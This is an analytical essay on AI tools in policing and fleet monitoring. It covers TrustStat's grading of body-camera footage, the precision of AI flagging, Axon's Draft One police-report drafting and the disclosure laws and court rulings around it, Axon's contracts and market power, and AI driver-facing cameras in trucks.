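Whether an officer treated someone fairly is a matter of judgment, so software that grades it can only be tested by comparing its grades with people's. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, 2026) describes TrustStat, a program by Polis Solutions that analyzes both speech and images. The US National Institute of Justice spent $836,000 on building and testing it. Thirty residents, 13 police supervisors and 23 academics rated ten videos from Dallas for neutrality, respect, trust and whether the officer let people have their say. The groups' median scores ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's was 89.49. The differences were not statistically significant.

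Comparing medians is a weak test. If people scored five videos at 80 and the other five at 100, while the software scored all ten at 90, the medians would be identical even though the software could not tell a good encounter from a bad one. With only ten videos, a lack of significant differences also proves little. Polis was a paid partner in the project, and its chief executive co-wrote the report. The original plan included a field experiment with Dallas officers, but the researchers dropped it, partly because the department was short of staff.

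*Artificial intelligence in police research* also tested TrustStat, comparing it with human coding of footage from Virginia Beach. The correlations were not strong. Officers who kept repeating commands scored lower for respect (a correlation of −0.38), and those whom people rated as more empathetic scored higher (0.22). These human ratings account for about 14% and 5% of the variation in the respect scores. Polis, the company behind TrustStat, had also designed the de-escalation training that the footage was meant to evaluate. When the researchers asked how it calculated the scores, Polis declined to explain, citing trade secrets, so an officer with a low score would have no way to challenge the reasoning behind it.

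### What 90% accuracy means in practice

Suppose a department records 10,000 encounters, 100 of which contain a violation, and its AI is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It flags 90 of the 100 violations. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 clean encounters, which is 990. The total is 1,080 flags, and the precision is

90 / 1,080 ≈ 8.3%

Flagging is a large improvement over random selection for choosing which recordings people watch. About one in 12 flagged recordings contains a violation, compared with one in 100 chosen at random. Finding 90 violations takes 1,080 flagged recordings or about 9,000 random ones. At 11 minutes each, the average length in the Washington trial, that is about 200 hours of viewing instead of 1,650. Ten violations go unflagged, so some random checks are still necessary.

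The same flags would be indefensible as grounds for automatic discipline, because 11 of every 12 penalties would go to officers who had done nothing wrong. Even if the AI were 99% accurate on both kinds of encounter, half of its flags would still be false. For 95% of the flags to be correct, the AI could wrongly flag only about one clean encounter in 2,000.

The New York model fell far short of that standard. Its top 300 recordings included about one in five of the encounters that were not stops. Precision was still 36.3% because unreported stops were common in the monitor's Level 2 sample. Among low-level encounters generally, the judges found unreported stops only 3% of the time, and the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%. The real figure might be higher, since Level 1 encounters are probably easier to rule out.

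False flags also add up for individual officers. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the language their models detect could feed New York's early intervention program, which identifies officers who may need retraining or closer supervision. At the hypothetical 90% accuracy, an officer with 200 clean encounters a year would receive about 20 false flags. An officer who works in noisy places or makes more stops could receive many more without behaving any worse. Counting only violations that a person had confirmed on the recording would avoid most of this problem.

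## Police reports drafted by AI from camera audio

Draft One, made by the camera maker Axon, writes the first version of a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer then corrects and signs it. Prosecutors and judges rely on the report, which is often the only official account of an incident (ACLU, 2024), whereas a flag from AI review only points a supervisor to a recording.

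A randomized trial in 2024 found that the software saved officers no significant time. In November 2026 an Arizona court commissioner complained in two cases that he could not tell how much of an officer's account an AI had written.

### From recording to signature

Suppose an officer breaks up a shoving match outside a bar. One man moves a hand toward his waistband, and the officer pins him against a wall and arrests him. The officer then uses Draft One to write the report, following the steps in Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026).

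As soon as the officer stops recording, the system uploads and transcribes the audio, and five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft report. Anyone with access to the recording can check the report against it for as long as the department keeps it. But the draft uses only the audio, so it will leave out a silent action, such as a hand movement, unless somebody mentioned it.

Background sound can also end up in a draft report. During a police call in Heber City, Utah, a television was playing *The Princess and the Frog*, and the AI's draft described the officer turning into a frog. A sergeant confirmed the error to the local station FOX 13, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). The department kept using AI and added more review. An officer would catch an error this obvious before signing, but the essay argues that the dangerous errors are plausible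 ones, such as writing that a man reached "into" his waistband when he had only reached toward it.

Axon's software got almost a third of the words wrong in the New York recordings. To compensate, the company advises officers to describe events aloud, repeat what people tell them and translate other languages for the camera, since Draft One works only in English. This gives the model more text, but more of that text comes from the officer. If the man outside the bar explains in Spanish that he was reaching for his phone, the draft will include his explanation only if the officer translates it. A defense lawyer could still find his original words on the recording.

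Before Draft One writes a report, the officer enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. By default, Draft One doesn't write reports on felonies or arrests, but a department can remove either restriction. An officer could also get around them by changing the answers, but the change would appear in the log, which records the answers given with each request.

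The software then suggests details the officer might add, and the officer types or dictates notes. The model combines the notes with the transcript into a narrative of about 200 to 800 words, usually in the first person. The log records that the officer added notes, but the system does not store the notes themselves.

When the audio lacks something the report needs, the draft may contain a bracketed instruction to insert it, and the officer cannot submit the report until the brackets are gone. Departments can turn on two further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences that the officer must delete, such as a claim about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The other requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Moving words around and filling in the brackets both count as changes, so an officer can meet the lower thresholds without questioning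 anything the model wrote. Axon does not save the edited versions.

Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that the report accurately reflects their memory and that they are willing to testify to it. Officers who paste the text into another company's records system can copy up to half of the draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks for the signature. The log would still show that they had requested a draft, but not how much of it they used in the report.

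### The officer's memory

American criminal courts generally do not admit a police report against a defendant at trial. The officer testifies instead, often months later and after rereading the report. The ACLU argues that reading an AI draft before writing anything down can contaminate the officer's memory. For example, an officer may sincerely remember a hand going into a waistband because the draft described it that way.

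Defenders of the software can argue that other sources already influence officers' memories. Officers talk to colleagues after an incident, and many watch their own footage before writing. A transcript may also preserve what people said better than a tired officer does at the end of a shift. These points support letting officers consult the recording more than they support giving them a draft, because a model has already chosen what the draft includes and how to phrase it. The officer's signature doesn't show that the draft left their memory unchanged, since someone with an altered memory would sign just as confidently.

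The ACLU claims in a later article that the problem cannot be solved even in theory, which seems too strong. Officers could dictate their own account before seeing any AI output, and the department could keep it. Draft One comes close with its notes, but it first shows the officer suggestions generated from the transcript, and it does not keep what the officer said. Recording a full account beforehand would also take some of the time the software is supposed to save. How much reading a draft changes an officer's memory is still unknown, because the main studies of Draft One measured time and quality.

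### The model's words and the officer's

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained reports, emails and software settings from police agencies for an investigation published in July 2025. It found that readers often could not tell which parts of a report the AI had generated. EFF's announcement said that if a report contained a lie or a biased description, nothing showed whether it came from the officer or the software.

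Police reply that it doesn't matter whether the officer or the software wrote a statement, because the officer signs the report and is responsible for every word. That reasoning works for disciplining officers but less well at trial. A defense lawyer who finds a false statement wants to know whether the officer invented it or failed to notice it, since a jury would treat a lie very differently from careless proofreading. An officer caught in a lie could also blame the software.

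Axon answered part of the criticism in December 2025 by introducing a setting that stores the original draft, so that a lawyer can compare it with the signed report. The setting is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. Departments can also have drafts deleted along with the footage, which may happen before they delete the report.

Even when the AI's draft is stored, a reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from, because the officer's notes aren't stored. Suppose the draft says that the man reached into his waistband, but nobody mentions it in the transcript. The officer may have typed it in the notes, or the model may have made it up. The log shows only that there were notes, not what they said. Storing the notes would let the reviewer check whether the officer had typed it.

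### What was seen and never said

A report on a fight has to describe movements, distances and injuries, but an audio transcript contains few of these. Critics worry that a model will fill the gaps with whatever usually happens in such incidents. To prevent this, Axon relies on the bracketed prompts and tells officers to add anything that nobody said aloud. The prompts work only where the model leaves a blank, and in Heber City it wrote a complete but false sentence instead.

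Officers can also speak their own interpretation of events into the recording. If the officer outside the bar shouts that the man is going for a gun, the words will be in the transcript whether or not he was, and the draft may well repeat them as fact. Officers could check the draft against the video, but under Axon's default settings, a newly created user role can read transcripts and use Draft One without permission to watch the footage. If a department overlooked this setting, its officers would certify drafts that they could not check against the video.

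Body-camera video is itself a source of bias. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments in which 2,119 participants watched the same incidents filmed by either a body camera or a dashboard camera. Those who watched the body-camera version judged the wearer's actions to be less intentional, in both staged scenes and real police videos. This was partly because a body camera hardly shows the wearer, and viewers judge intent partly by how prominent someone is in the picture.

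Jurors also hear testimony and argument, which may weaken the effect. Still, the experiments suggest that a supervisor who checks a draft only against body-camera video sees the event from the angle that favors the officer. Footage from a patrol car or a bystander would be a better check on whether the officer meant to push the man so hard.

### Does it save time?

When Axon launched Draft One in April 2024, its press release quoted an officer whose agency had cut the time spent on reports by 82%. Ian Adams, who also led the Truleo trials in Aurora and Richland County, tested the claim that spring with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission.

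Officers with the software took an average of 30 minutes less per report, but the standard error was 40 minutes, so the software could have saved or added a lot of time. The researchers had planned for report times to vary by about 47 minutes. The actual variation was more than ten times as large, apparently because some reports stayed open for many hours, so the analysis was much less sensitive than planned.

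The study's additional analyses are more informative. With the longest 5% of reports excluded, reports written with AI took about 3 minutes longer than the 47-minute average for those written without it. The 95% range runs from 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. Excluding the longest reports could hide a benefit on complicated cases, but an analysis that kept every report and used a logarithmic scale also found almost no difference, with a range of roughly 20% either way. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant time saving.

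Adams and colleagues suggest two explanations. Many officers already use templates for routine incidents, and much of the work is data entry, with a separate record for each witness and each piece of property. If the narrative took only 10 of the 47 minutes, an 82% cut would save about 8 minutes. Checking the draft may also use up the time officers save on typing.

Manchester stopped using Draft One in 2024, and so did Anchorage, Alaska, which saw no time savings, according to Techdirt. The same article describes a department where most officers still believed the software made them faster, although the data showed it didn't. This may explain why testimonials differ from trial results.

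These results come from 2024, when Draft One ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Much stronger models are now available, and Axon has added features such as the suggested details. Better drafts should need fewer corrections, but they won't shorten the data entry unless the software does that too. A 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, which the ACLU cites, found that a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

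Adams also worked on a newer study of report quality, in which 92 officers of sergeant's rank or above reviewed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports the AI had helped write, but they rated those reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The AI-assisted reports also used longer words, were harder to read, and were no better in overall quality.

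The accuracy finding (p = 0.038) would fail a Bonferroni correction because accuracy was one of five ratings. The ratings also reflect how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, which may differ from how well they matched events. A stronger test would have people compare drafts, signed reports and footage line by line. Adams nevertheless says that no independent evaluation supports the sellers' claims of speed or quality.

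### Disclosure laws

Utah and California have passed laws on AI-written police reports. The table compares Utah's SB 180 (Utah Legislature, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) with California's SB 524 (enacted text in AGORA, *California SB 524*).

| Requirement | Utah, from May 2025 | California, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI in the report | Yes | Yes, in prescribed words |
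| Name the AI program | No | Yes |
| Author's certification | Has reviewed the report for accuracy | Has reviewed it, and the facts are true |
| Keep the AI's first draft | No | Yes, as long as the final report |
| Record who used AI and which footage | No | Yes |
| Limit what the vendor does with police data | No | Yes, with exceptions |

Utah's law requires police reports to disclose that AI was involved but not what it contributed. California's law goes much further by requiring departments to keep the AI draft. The state's public defenders supported it, and their association complained in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth". The law doesn't require prosecutors to hand over the draft, so defendants have to obtain it under the ordinary rules on disclosing evidence.

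The California law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This protects officers from having the AI's mistakes treated as their own words. It may also make it harder for a defense lawyer to present a change between the draft and the final report as the officer changing their story. The law does not require departments to keep the officer's notes.

Vendors may not sell or share the police data they process, but they may access it for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement". That exception could let a model provider improve its product with recordings of people who never agreed to that use. The law sets no penalty for violations and does not make a report inadmissible if the department loses the draft.

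The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police departments to publish which safeguards their AI tools offered and whether officers could switch them off. A judge could still have admitted evidence from a department that ignored the rule. The state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0 in February 2026, but the House never passed it, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026).

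Some prosecutors have gone further than the legislators. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that "for now" it would not accept narratives produced with the help of AI, but left open reconsidering if the products improve. EFF describes this as a ban on using AI to write reports, although the memo it quotes only refuses to accept them. The refusal still has considerable force, because police need prosecutors to bring charges.

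### Two rulings in Arizona

On October 29, 2026, an Arizona state trooper stopped a man who was allegedly driving about 100 miles per hour in Phoenix. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in sobriety tests. The report ended with a disclosure that AI from Truleo had helped write it. Daniel Fenzel, a county Superior Court commissioner, said he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the allegations. He found no probable cause, the basic level of evidence needed to hold someone, and released the driver.

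Fenzel's ruling left prosecutors free to continue the case, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). Henderson's *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (2026) reports that the driver then missed his next court date.

The state police answered that the trooper remains the author, must check the draft against the footage, and needs a supervisor's approval. If the trooper did observe what the report describes, there was plainly probable cause. But Fenzel couldn't tell from the disclosure which observations came from the trooper. The disclosure attributed everything to "the officer's account" without explaining what the AI had done with that account.

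The second case came from Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, where police arrested a woman on November 12 after a family dispute. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that the officer had used Draft One and included Axon's standard acknowledgment. Fenzel rejected the felony charge because the report described no specific threats and no movement toward the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two misdemeanors, so he will accept an AI-drafted report in some circumstances, but he gave the evidence limited weight because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed.

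Draft One's default settings would have blocked its use for this incident, since they exclude both arrests and felony charges. Either Gilbert had removed those restrictions or the officer had described the incident differently to the software, and the log would show which.

One commissioner made both decisions at an early stage of criminal cases, and they do not bind other courts. Neither concerned the use of such a report at trial or a defense request for the original draft.

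The county's prosecutors had already tried to help by emailing police agencies a model disclosure on November 10, as Grigg (2026) first reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. According to The Phoenix Focal, the model text states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organization, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. The prosecutors admitted that they did not know exactly what judges wanted.

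The wording may suit an officer who uses AI to tidy up a finished report, but it fits Draft One poorly, because Draft One selects facts from a transcript and writes the account before the officer has written anything. An officer who added that wording to a Draft One report could be signing a false description of how the report was written. A more useful disclosure would attach the first draft and the officer's notes, so that a judge could see what the AI and the officer had each contributed. The release of the driver gives officers a reason not to mention AI where no law or policy requires them to disclose it.

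## Axon: one company as camera maker, footage store and AI supplier

Axon sells Draft One as part of a larger package. The company makes the camera that records an officer's work, stores the recordings and supplies the AI that transcribes and searches them, often under a single ten-year contract. Police departments own their footage, but changing suppliers is so expensive that several cities have signed new contracts with Axon without seeking other bids.

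### How the parts fit together

At the end of a shift, the recordings go from the camera to Axon Evidence, the company's cloud archive. Axon's AI tools transcribe, translate, summarize and search footage directly in that archive, and one of them, Draft One, writes reports from it. A department that already stores its footage there can start using these tools without moving any files, while a competitor first needs access to the archive.

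Axon's storage prices also favor its own cameras. Under Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2025), the standard terms it offered a Texas sheriff's office, "unlimited" storage covers recordings from Axon devices and recordings that partner agencies share through Axon Evidence. A department that bought another company's cameras would need a separate plan to keep all its recordings in one place.

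Bundling can save money. Glenwood Springs, a small city in Colorado, agreed to pay Axon $2.4 million over ten years for body and dash cameras, Tasers, virtual-reality training, drones, license plate readers and Draft One. According to the Post Independent's *Glenwood Springs approves Axon public safety technology contract*, officials expected to save $100,000 to $150,000 a year. The deal replaced two competitors, Motorola for cameras and Flock Safety for plate readers.

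### Baltimore's $153 million contract

Baltimore's police have used Axon body cameras since 2016. On May 6, 2026, the city's spending board approved a new $153.2 million contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2036. The city did not invite bids, and officials admitted that they had not looked at competitors' products or prices, according to *After Motorola says it could drastically cut the price* (Reutter, 2026) on the local news site Baltimore Brew. Three members who answer to the mayor voted for the contract, Council President Zeke Cohen voted against it, and the comptroller abstained.

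The city paid Axon $5.9 million in 2025, according to The Banner, another Baltimore news outlet. The new contract costs about $10.1 million a year for the first two years, when the police can use the AI tools for free. If they keep the tools, the price rises to $16.6 million a year in June 2028. Two years at the lower price and eight at the higher one come to $153 million, so the total the board approved includes the price of keeping the AI tools after the trial. At the lower price for all ten years, the contract would cost about $101 million, so the AI seems to account for around $52 million, a third of the total.

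That is hard to reconcile with the breakdown in Reutter's *Baltimore to spend a record amount on new police technology* (2026), where the two most expensive items are virtual-reality training at $48.2 million and new Tasers at $47.9 million. Subtracting those and the AI would leave about $5 million for ten years of cameras, storage and everything else. The prices Axon assigns to the parts of a bundle are evidently a poor guide to what each part costs, so it is difficult for a city to compare any one part with a competitor's offer.

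Motorola told the board that the city could save at least 50%, or more than $50 million. Since $50 million is only a third of the total, the percentage presumably applied to the products Motorola would replace. Motorola's vice president also said that Axon charges 50% to 100% more than Motorola but cuts its first quote by over 65% when it learns that Motorola will bid. If Motorola's price were $100, Axon would start at $150 to $200 and drop to less than $70. Either Axon undercuts its competitor heavily when it has to or Motorola exaggerated, and the city could have found out which by inviting bids.

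City officials had practical reasons for staying with Axon. A procurement memo said that changing suppliers would require "a complete hardware overhaul". The police would also have had to retrain thousands of employees, and Axon had spent four years adapting a records system to the department, The Banner reported. Officials feared that a switch could set back compliance with the city's federal consent decree. Axon estimates that the contract will save Baltimore at least $7 million a year through bundling and higher productivity. The productivity savings are doubtful, because Draft One saved officers no significant time in the Manchester trial.

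### The cost of leaving

City Administrator Faith Leach said Baltimore had negotiated a way out of its contract if it runs short of money. Axon's standard terms similarly let a customer end the contract if its government does not provide the funds. A customer can also leave if Axon breaks the agreement and fails to fix the problem within 30 days, but the terms don't include a general right to leave for a better option.

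A customer that leaves early must pay the difference between the list price of its devices and what it has paid for them, so a larger discount means a larger exit fee. Clackamas County in Oregon, for example, put the benefit of a bundled ten-year plan at about $14 million, though only part of such a discount would apply to devices. A customer that has run out of money can avoid the fee by returning the devices within 30 days, but would then have to police without those cameras and Tasers until it could replace them.

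Cities can get better terms. Staff at the City of Savannah, Georgia, proposed a $26.8 million agreement with Axon that lasts one year and has nine annual renewal options. Over ten years, the commitment would be similar to Baltimore's, but Savannah could reconsider it every year. Switching suppliers would still mean paying to replace equipment and retrain officers.

### Owning the footage and controlling it

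Under Axon's standard terms, the police department owns its footage and is responsible for sharing, managing and deleting it. Axon may open the footage to fix problems, maintain the service or enforce the agreement. Cities can negotiate changes, so Baltimore's contract may differ.

Axon controls the system that makes the footage usable. When a contract ends, the customer has 90 days to retrieve its files and can do nothing else with the archive. Axon then deletes the files unless the law forbids it. If a department with 2,000 officers recorded as much as Washington's did, about 120 hours per officer a year, and kept everything for three years, it would have to move 720,000 hours of video in 90 days, or 8,000 hours a day. That is feasible with a fast connection and careful planning, especially if the department starts before the contract ends.

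Downloading the files is free, but making them work in another system may be harder. Axon charges for extra help and doesn't guarantee that another system will be able to read them. Under Santa Ana's 2026 contract with Axon, moving data out is also a separate service, and the city must check for itself that everything has arrived.

Axon's latest standard terms, the July version of its *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2026), allow it to suspend a customer's access for unpaid fees. The suspension clause in the 2025 version did not include this ground. A police department could lose access to evidence during a billing dispute. Axon can also change its products' features without telling customers.

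Another clause in the 2026 terms restricts customers from using Axon's products to monitor the products' performance or for "benchmarking" unless the agreement authorizes it. Axon might never enforce this against a police department, but a strict reading could cover trials like Manchester's, which provide most of the independent evidence about Draft One. Axon's terms also make the department responsible for checking the accuracy of AI-generated reports, so it bears the risk of errors without a clear right to measure them.

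### What Axon may learn from customers' footage

Under the 2025 terms, Axon enrolls customers by default in its Customer Experience Improvement Program, which lets it use their footage to develop current and future products. Customers can withdraw at any time. The program's 2021 terms also enrolled customers by default (Axon, 2021).

The program has two tiers. In the default tier, Axon may copy pieces of footage but must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to ensure that nobody can link them to a particular person. To improve transcription, for example, it would remove identifying words, split the text into single words and mix them with words from other sources. To detect gunshots, it would take sound clips of less than a second that contain no speech. In the second tier, which a customer must agree to in writing, Axon may use footage without guaranteed anonymization for work that anonymized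 data can't support. Single words are probably of little use for training a model to summarize an arrest, so the footage most valuable for AI training is likely to be in the second tier.

If a customer withdraws consent, Axon must stop using the customer's footage and delete the copied pieces within 30 days. It must also delete anything derived from them that could reasonably be traced to the customer. A model trained on footage from many departments probably could not be traced to any one of them, so Axon could keep the model. Only the department, not the officers or the people they film, can give or withdraw consent.

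The July 2026 terms are narrower on their face. Axon may use footage only to run, support and secure its services and enforce the agreement, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. But the agreement also incorporates appendices for particular products, and these could allow more. The AI appendix of Santa Ana's 2026 contract with Axon lists opting in to the improvement program alongside giving Axon feedback on how its AI performs. This could mean that Axon shares data only from customers who opt in, or that it expects customers who use its AI to opt in. A city should settle which it means before signing.

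Axon also learns from how officers use its software. Form One is an AI tool that suggests entries for police forms. Axon's *Form One Addendum* (2026) proposes recording which fields the tool filled in correctly and where it made mistakes, without storing the content of the reports. These records would help Axon find the tool's weak points and give it a measure of errors that competitors and outside researchers don't have.

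Stenlund (2026), in *Miljontals bilister registrerade av AI-kameror*, reports that California drivers filed a class action in San Francisco in early November. They accuse Axon of unlawfully collecting and storing information on millions of drivers through its AI plate readers, which are separate from the cameras officers wear.

### Market share and the antitrust cases

More than 80% of major city police departments in the United States use Axon body cameras, and Tasers have over 90% of the stun gun market, according to the Baltimore police spokesperson quoted in The Banner. The spokesperson was defending the purchase and may have got the figures from Axon. The 80% is a share of large departments, not of all sales. The figures fit Axon's long list of big customers, and it is clearly the dominant supplier, but its exact share of the whole market is uncertain.

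In 2018 Axon bought a competitor, the body-camera maker VieVu, from the equipment company Safariland. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged the purchase, and Axon responded by arguing that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional. In April 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal courts could hear Axon's challenge. The FTC later dropped its case, as PYMNTS's *FTC drops case against Axon after Supreme Court victory* reports, so there was no ruling on whether the purchase harmed competition. A vice president of Axon said the company had been protecting its intellectual property and investors.

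Local governments then brought their own suit in federal court in New Jersey. They allege that Axon unlawfully monopolized the markets for body cameras and long-range stun guns by buying VieVu and agreeing with Safariland not to compete. Baltimore is one of the plaintiffs, according to *In Re Axon VieVu Antitrust Litigation*, a page by Cohen Milstein, the law firm representing the city. Baltimore has also signed a ten-year contract with Axon without competitive bidding.

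The harm to competition from Axon's purchase of VieVu depends on how strong a rival VieVu was. PYMNTS describes VieVu as struggling, and if it would have failed anyway, the purchase did less damage. The plaintiffs say it was Axon's closest competitor in body cameras. The judge in *In re Axon* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2025) did not have to decide between these accounts, because at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

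That ruling, on January 31, 2025, largely favored Axon. The judge dismissed the claims about stun guns. He also rejected the argument that the non-compete agreement was automatically illegal, because no court had treated such a provision that way when it was part of an acquisition, according to MLex's *Axon, Safariland get US antitrust claims trimmed in case over tasers* (2025). The claim that Axon has maintained a monopoly in body cameras survived, according to Foretek's *Axon Gets Cities' Antitrust Case Largely Tossed* (2025). Cohen Milstein still listed the case as current in July 2026. A win for the cities would probably bring them compensation for past overcharging, but it would not make an archive cheaper to move.

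### Who else can get the footage

Because the department controls sharing, people outside it usually depend on the department, prosecutors or a court for access to footage. Officers often see it first. In 2019, about 92% of departments let officers watch their recordings before giving a statement, and five years later 56% did, according to R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*. An officer who has seen the video can fit a statement to it, while a suspect or complainant usually has to speak from memory.

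Defendants have the strongest claim to access. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the defense, and state rules often require them to hand over more. Axon sells prosecutors tools for this, including a disclosure portal, download links and a way to share cases with public defenders. A defense lawyer who receives a download link gets the video, but not necessarily the software for searching it. In April 2026, the district attorney in Clackamas County asked for approval of a contract worth about $1.9 million for Axon's AI video-analysis tools (Clackamas County, *Approval of a Contract with Axon Enterprise for video evidence analysis*, 2026). In a case with 200 hours of footage, a prosecutor with these tools can find a useful remark in minutes, while a defender without them may never find it.

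Complainants, families and journalists mostly rely on public-records laws to get police video, and these laws vary by state. Colorado requires departments to release video within 21 days of a police shooting. Elsewhere, families of people killed by police sometimes wait months or years, according to the R Street Institute. The institute also notes that critics accuse departments of releasing footage that supports their own account and withholding incriminating video.

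A department can also withhold footage by being slow. New York takes about six months on average to decide a request, nearly nine times as long as Colorado allows for footage of shootings. Some delay is justified, because body cameras film inside homes and hospitals and during interviews with victims, and staff must blur or mute many details before release. Some recordings are also evidence in open investigations. But a department can give the same reasons to hide embarrassing footage, and outsiders can't tell when it does without seeing the video. Axon also sells software that speeds up redaction, which weakens the case for long delays.

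Oversight bodies need access to footage that nobody has complained about. New York's federal monitor had court authority to get it, but the researchers on the AI study still had to correct transcripts inside Axon's system. São Paulo's Military Police keeps its own archive and has repeatedly refused public defenders access, so taking storage away from a private company would not by itself give outsiders access.

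### Power over rivals and over police

Axon's power over competing suppliers is well documented. City of Toronto's *Non-Competitive Contract with Axon Enterprises Inc* cites "vendor lock-in", the difficulty of switching suppliers, among the reasons for buying from Axon without a competition. In San Jose, California, officials warned of the company's "extensive leverage", according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose approves expanded Taser body cam contract for police*. The council then unanimously approved an extension to 2031 that raised the estimated cost by $9.3 million to $17.4 million (Local News Matters' *San Jose approves expanded Taser body cam deal with Axon* (2025)).

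Axon's power over the police is narrower. It can raise prices, choose the default settings and decide which AI tools appear in the archive. The defaults matter because many departments never change them. For example, Draft One does not keep the first draft by default, which affects what a defense lawyer can later find out. But departments still decide when officers record, who may see the footage and whether anyone is disciplined, and the contracts give Axon no say in how officers treat people. Departments can also drop Axon's tools, as Manchester and Anchorage did with Draft One.

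Police departments and Axon also have little reason to disagree over access to footage, since few departments would pay extra for features that help outsiders investigate them. Axon's position therefore mainly hurts its competitors and the taxpayers who cover the higher prices. Defendants and complainants face much the same obstacles as before, except that police and prosecutors now have better tools for searching the footage.

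Cohen thinks the relationship has already gone too far. In June 2026 he voted against adding $2.5 million to Baltimore's expiring Axon contract. His office said the city was "deeply entangled with Axon", according to Reutter's *Zeke Cohen flags spending on high-tech police equipment* (2026). The end of the free AI trial in 2028 will test that view. If Baltimore can then decline the AI and keep paying about $10 million a year, it will have kept some bargaining power.

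## Driver-facing AI cameras in trucks and the role of insurers

Many trucking companies, or carriers, now film their drivers with a camera in the cab, and AI software checks the video for phone use, drowsiness or an unfastened seat belt. In the best-controlled study, which predates the AI versions, risky driving fell clearly when supervisors reviewed clips with drivers, but a warning light in the cab had no clear effect on its own. The study did not measure crashes.

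Insurers like the footage because it helps them settle claims, but they have mostly left the choice of camera to the carriers. In an industry survey published in 2023, no insurer required a driver-facing camera, and about a fifth offered a lower premium for one.

Driver-facing cameras are becoming more common in trucks. Deeley Insurance's *Growing Acceptance of In-Cab Camera Technology* cites a trade survey in which 35% of fleets had dual-facing cameras, which film both the road and the driver, in 2025, up from less than 25% in earlier years.

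### From a phone in the hand to the manager's queue

When a driver picks up a phone at 65 miles per hour, an AI model recognizes the phone in the camera's video of the cab. According to SureCam, which sells such cameras, the driver hears a chime before they have dialed. A driver whose eyes close for two seconds also hears a warning. The model scores each event by severity, so the safety manager sees a ranked queue instead of hours of footage.

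Some products also automate the response to camera events. CCJ's *Surveys highlight the power of AI in safety* reports that Teletrac Navman's cameras feed events into a model that recommends coaching for the driver. In June 2026, Netradyne, another camera maker, added AI agents that respond to the camera data. The company describes "systems that actively drive what should happen next" (quoted in Lockridge, 2026, *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response*).

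Event-based and always-on cameras both film the whole drive, but an always-on camera saves all the footage, while an event-based camera saves only short clips. A typical clip lasts 30 seconds and starts 15 seconds before the trigger, so the camera must already have been recording and overwriting unsaved footage.

The carrier usually has custody of the footage, but the camera maker may see the clips first. When the large carrier Swift installed cameras in 2015, the clips went to the maker, Lytx, and Swift received only those that Lytx judged significant, according to Fortune (2015).

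Older cameras relied on a motion sensor that reacted to hard braking or swerving, and human reviewers then watched the clips. A driver who texted while driving smoothly did not trigger the sensor. AI models can catch this driver because they detect the phone itself. *Nauto Demonstrates Strong Performance in Distracted Driving Detection and Alert Timing* (Work Truck, 2025) reports that a camera made by Nauto detected phone use every time in a December 2024 test by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. That detection rate does not measure how often the camera mistakes another object, such as a wallet, for a phone.

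### Does the driving improve?

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) followed 625 drivers at 20 sites for about two years (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*). Some drivers delivered goods to convenience stores, and others drove pickups to oil and gas wells. All 315 vehicles had a camera facing the driver and another facing the road.

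At one group of sites, drivers first got only a light in the cab that flashed yellow or red after a harsh maneuver. Later they also got weekly coaching from a supervisor who watched their clips with them. A second group got the same feedback in the opposite order. The control group had cameras but no individual feedback.

Drivers learn to "drive softer" to avoid setting off the camera, and the supplier normally adjusts the triggers so that it keeps getting clips. For the study, the supplier left one set of triggers unchanged and drew one clip per vehicle per day at random. The supplier's reviewers then looked for serious risks such as texting or driving the wrong way.

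The odds that a clip showed serious risk fell in all groups. Relative to the control group, they fell a further 48% with coaching and lights together (95% range 18% to 67%) and a further 14% with lights alone (95% range from a 49% fall to a 43% rise). Supervisors logged a coaching session with 88% of the drivers who had a serious event during the coaching period, so the program was carried out largely as planned.

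The ranges are probably too narrow, because supervisors coached whole sites and only five sites served as controls, but the analysis accounted only for repeated clips from the same vehicle. The 13 oil and gas sites were randomly assigned to groups, but the company chose the group for each of the seven delivery sites. The difference between the coached and control groups was largest in the final period, after all the feedback had stopped. Lasting habits could explain why the benefit persisted, but not easily why it grew, so something may have changed at the control sites.

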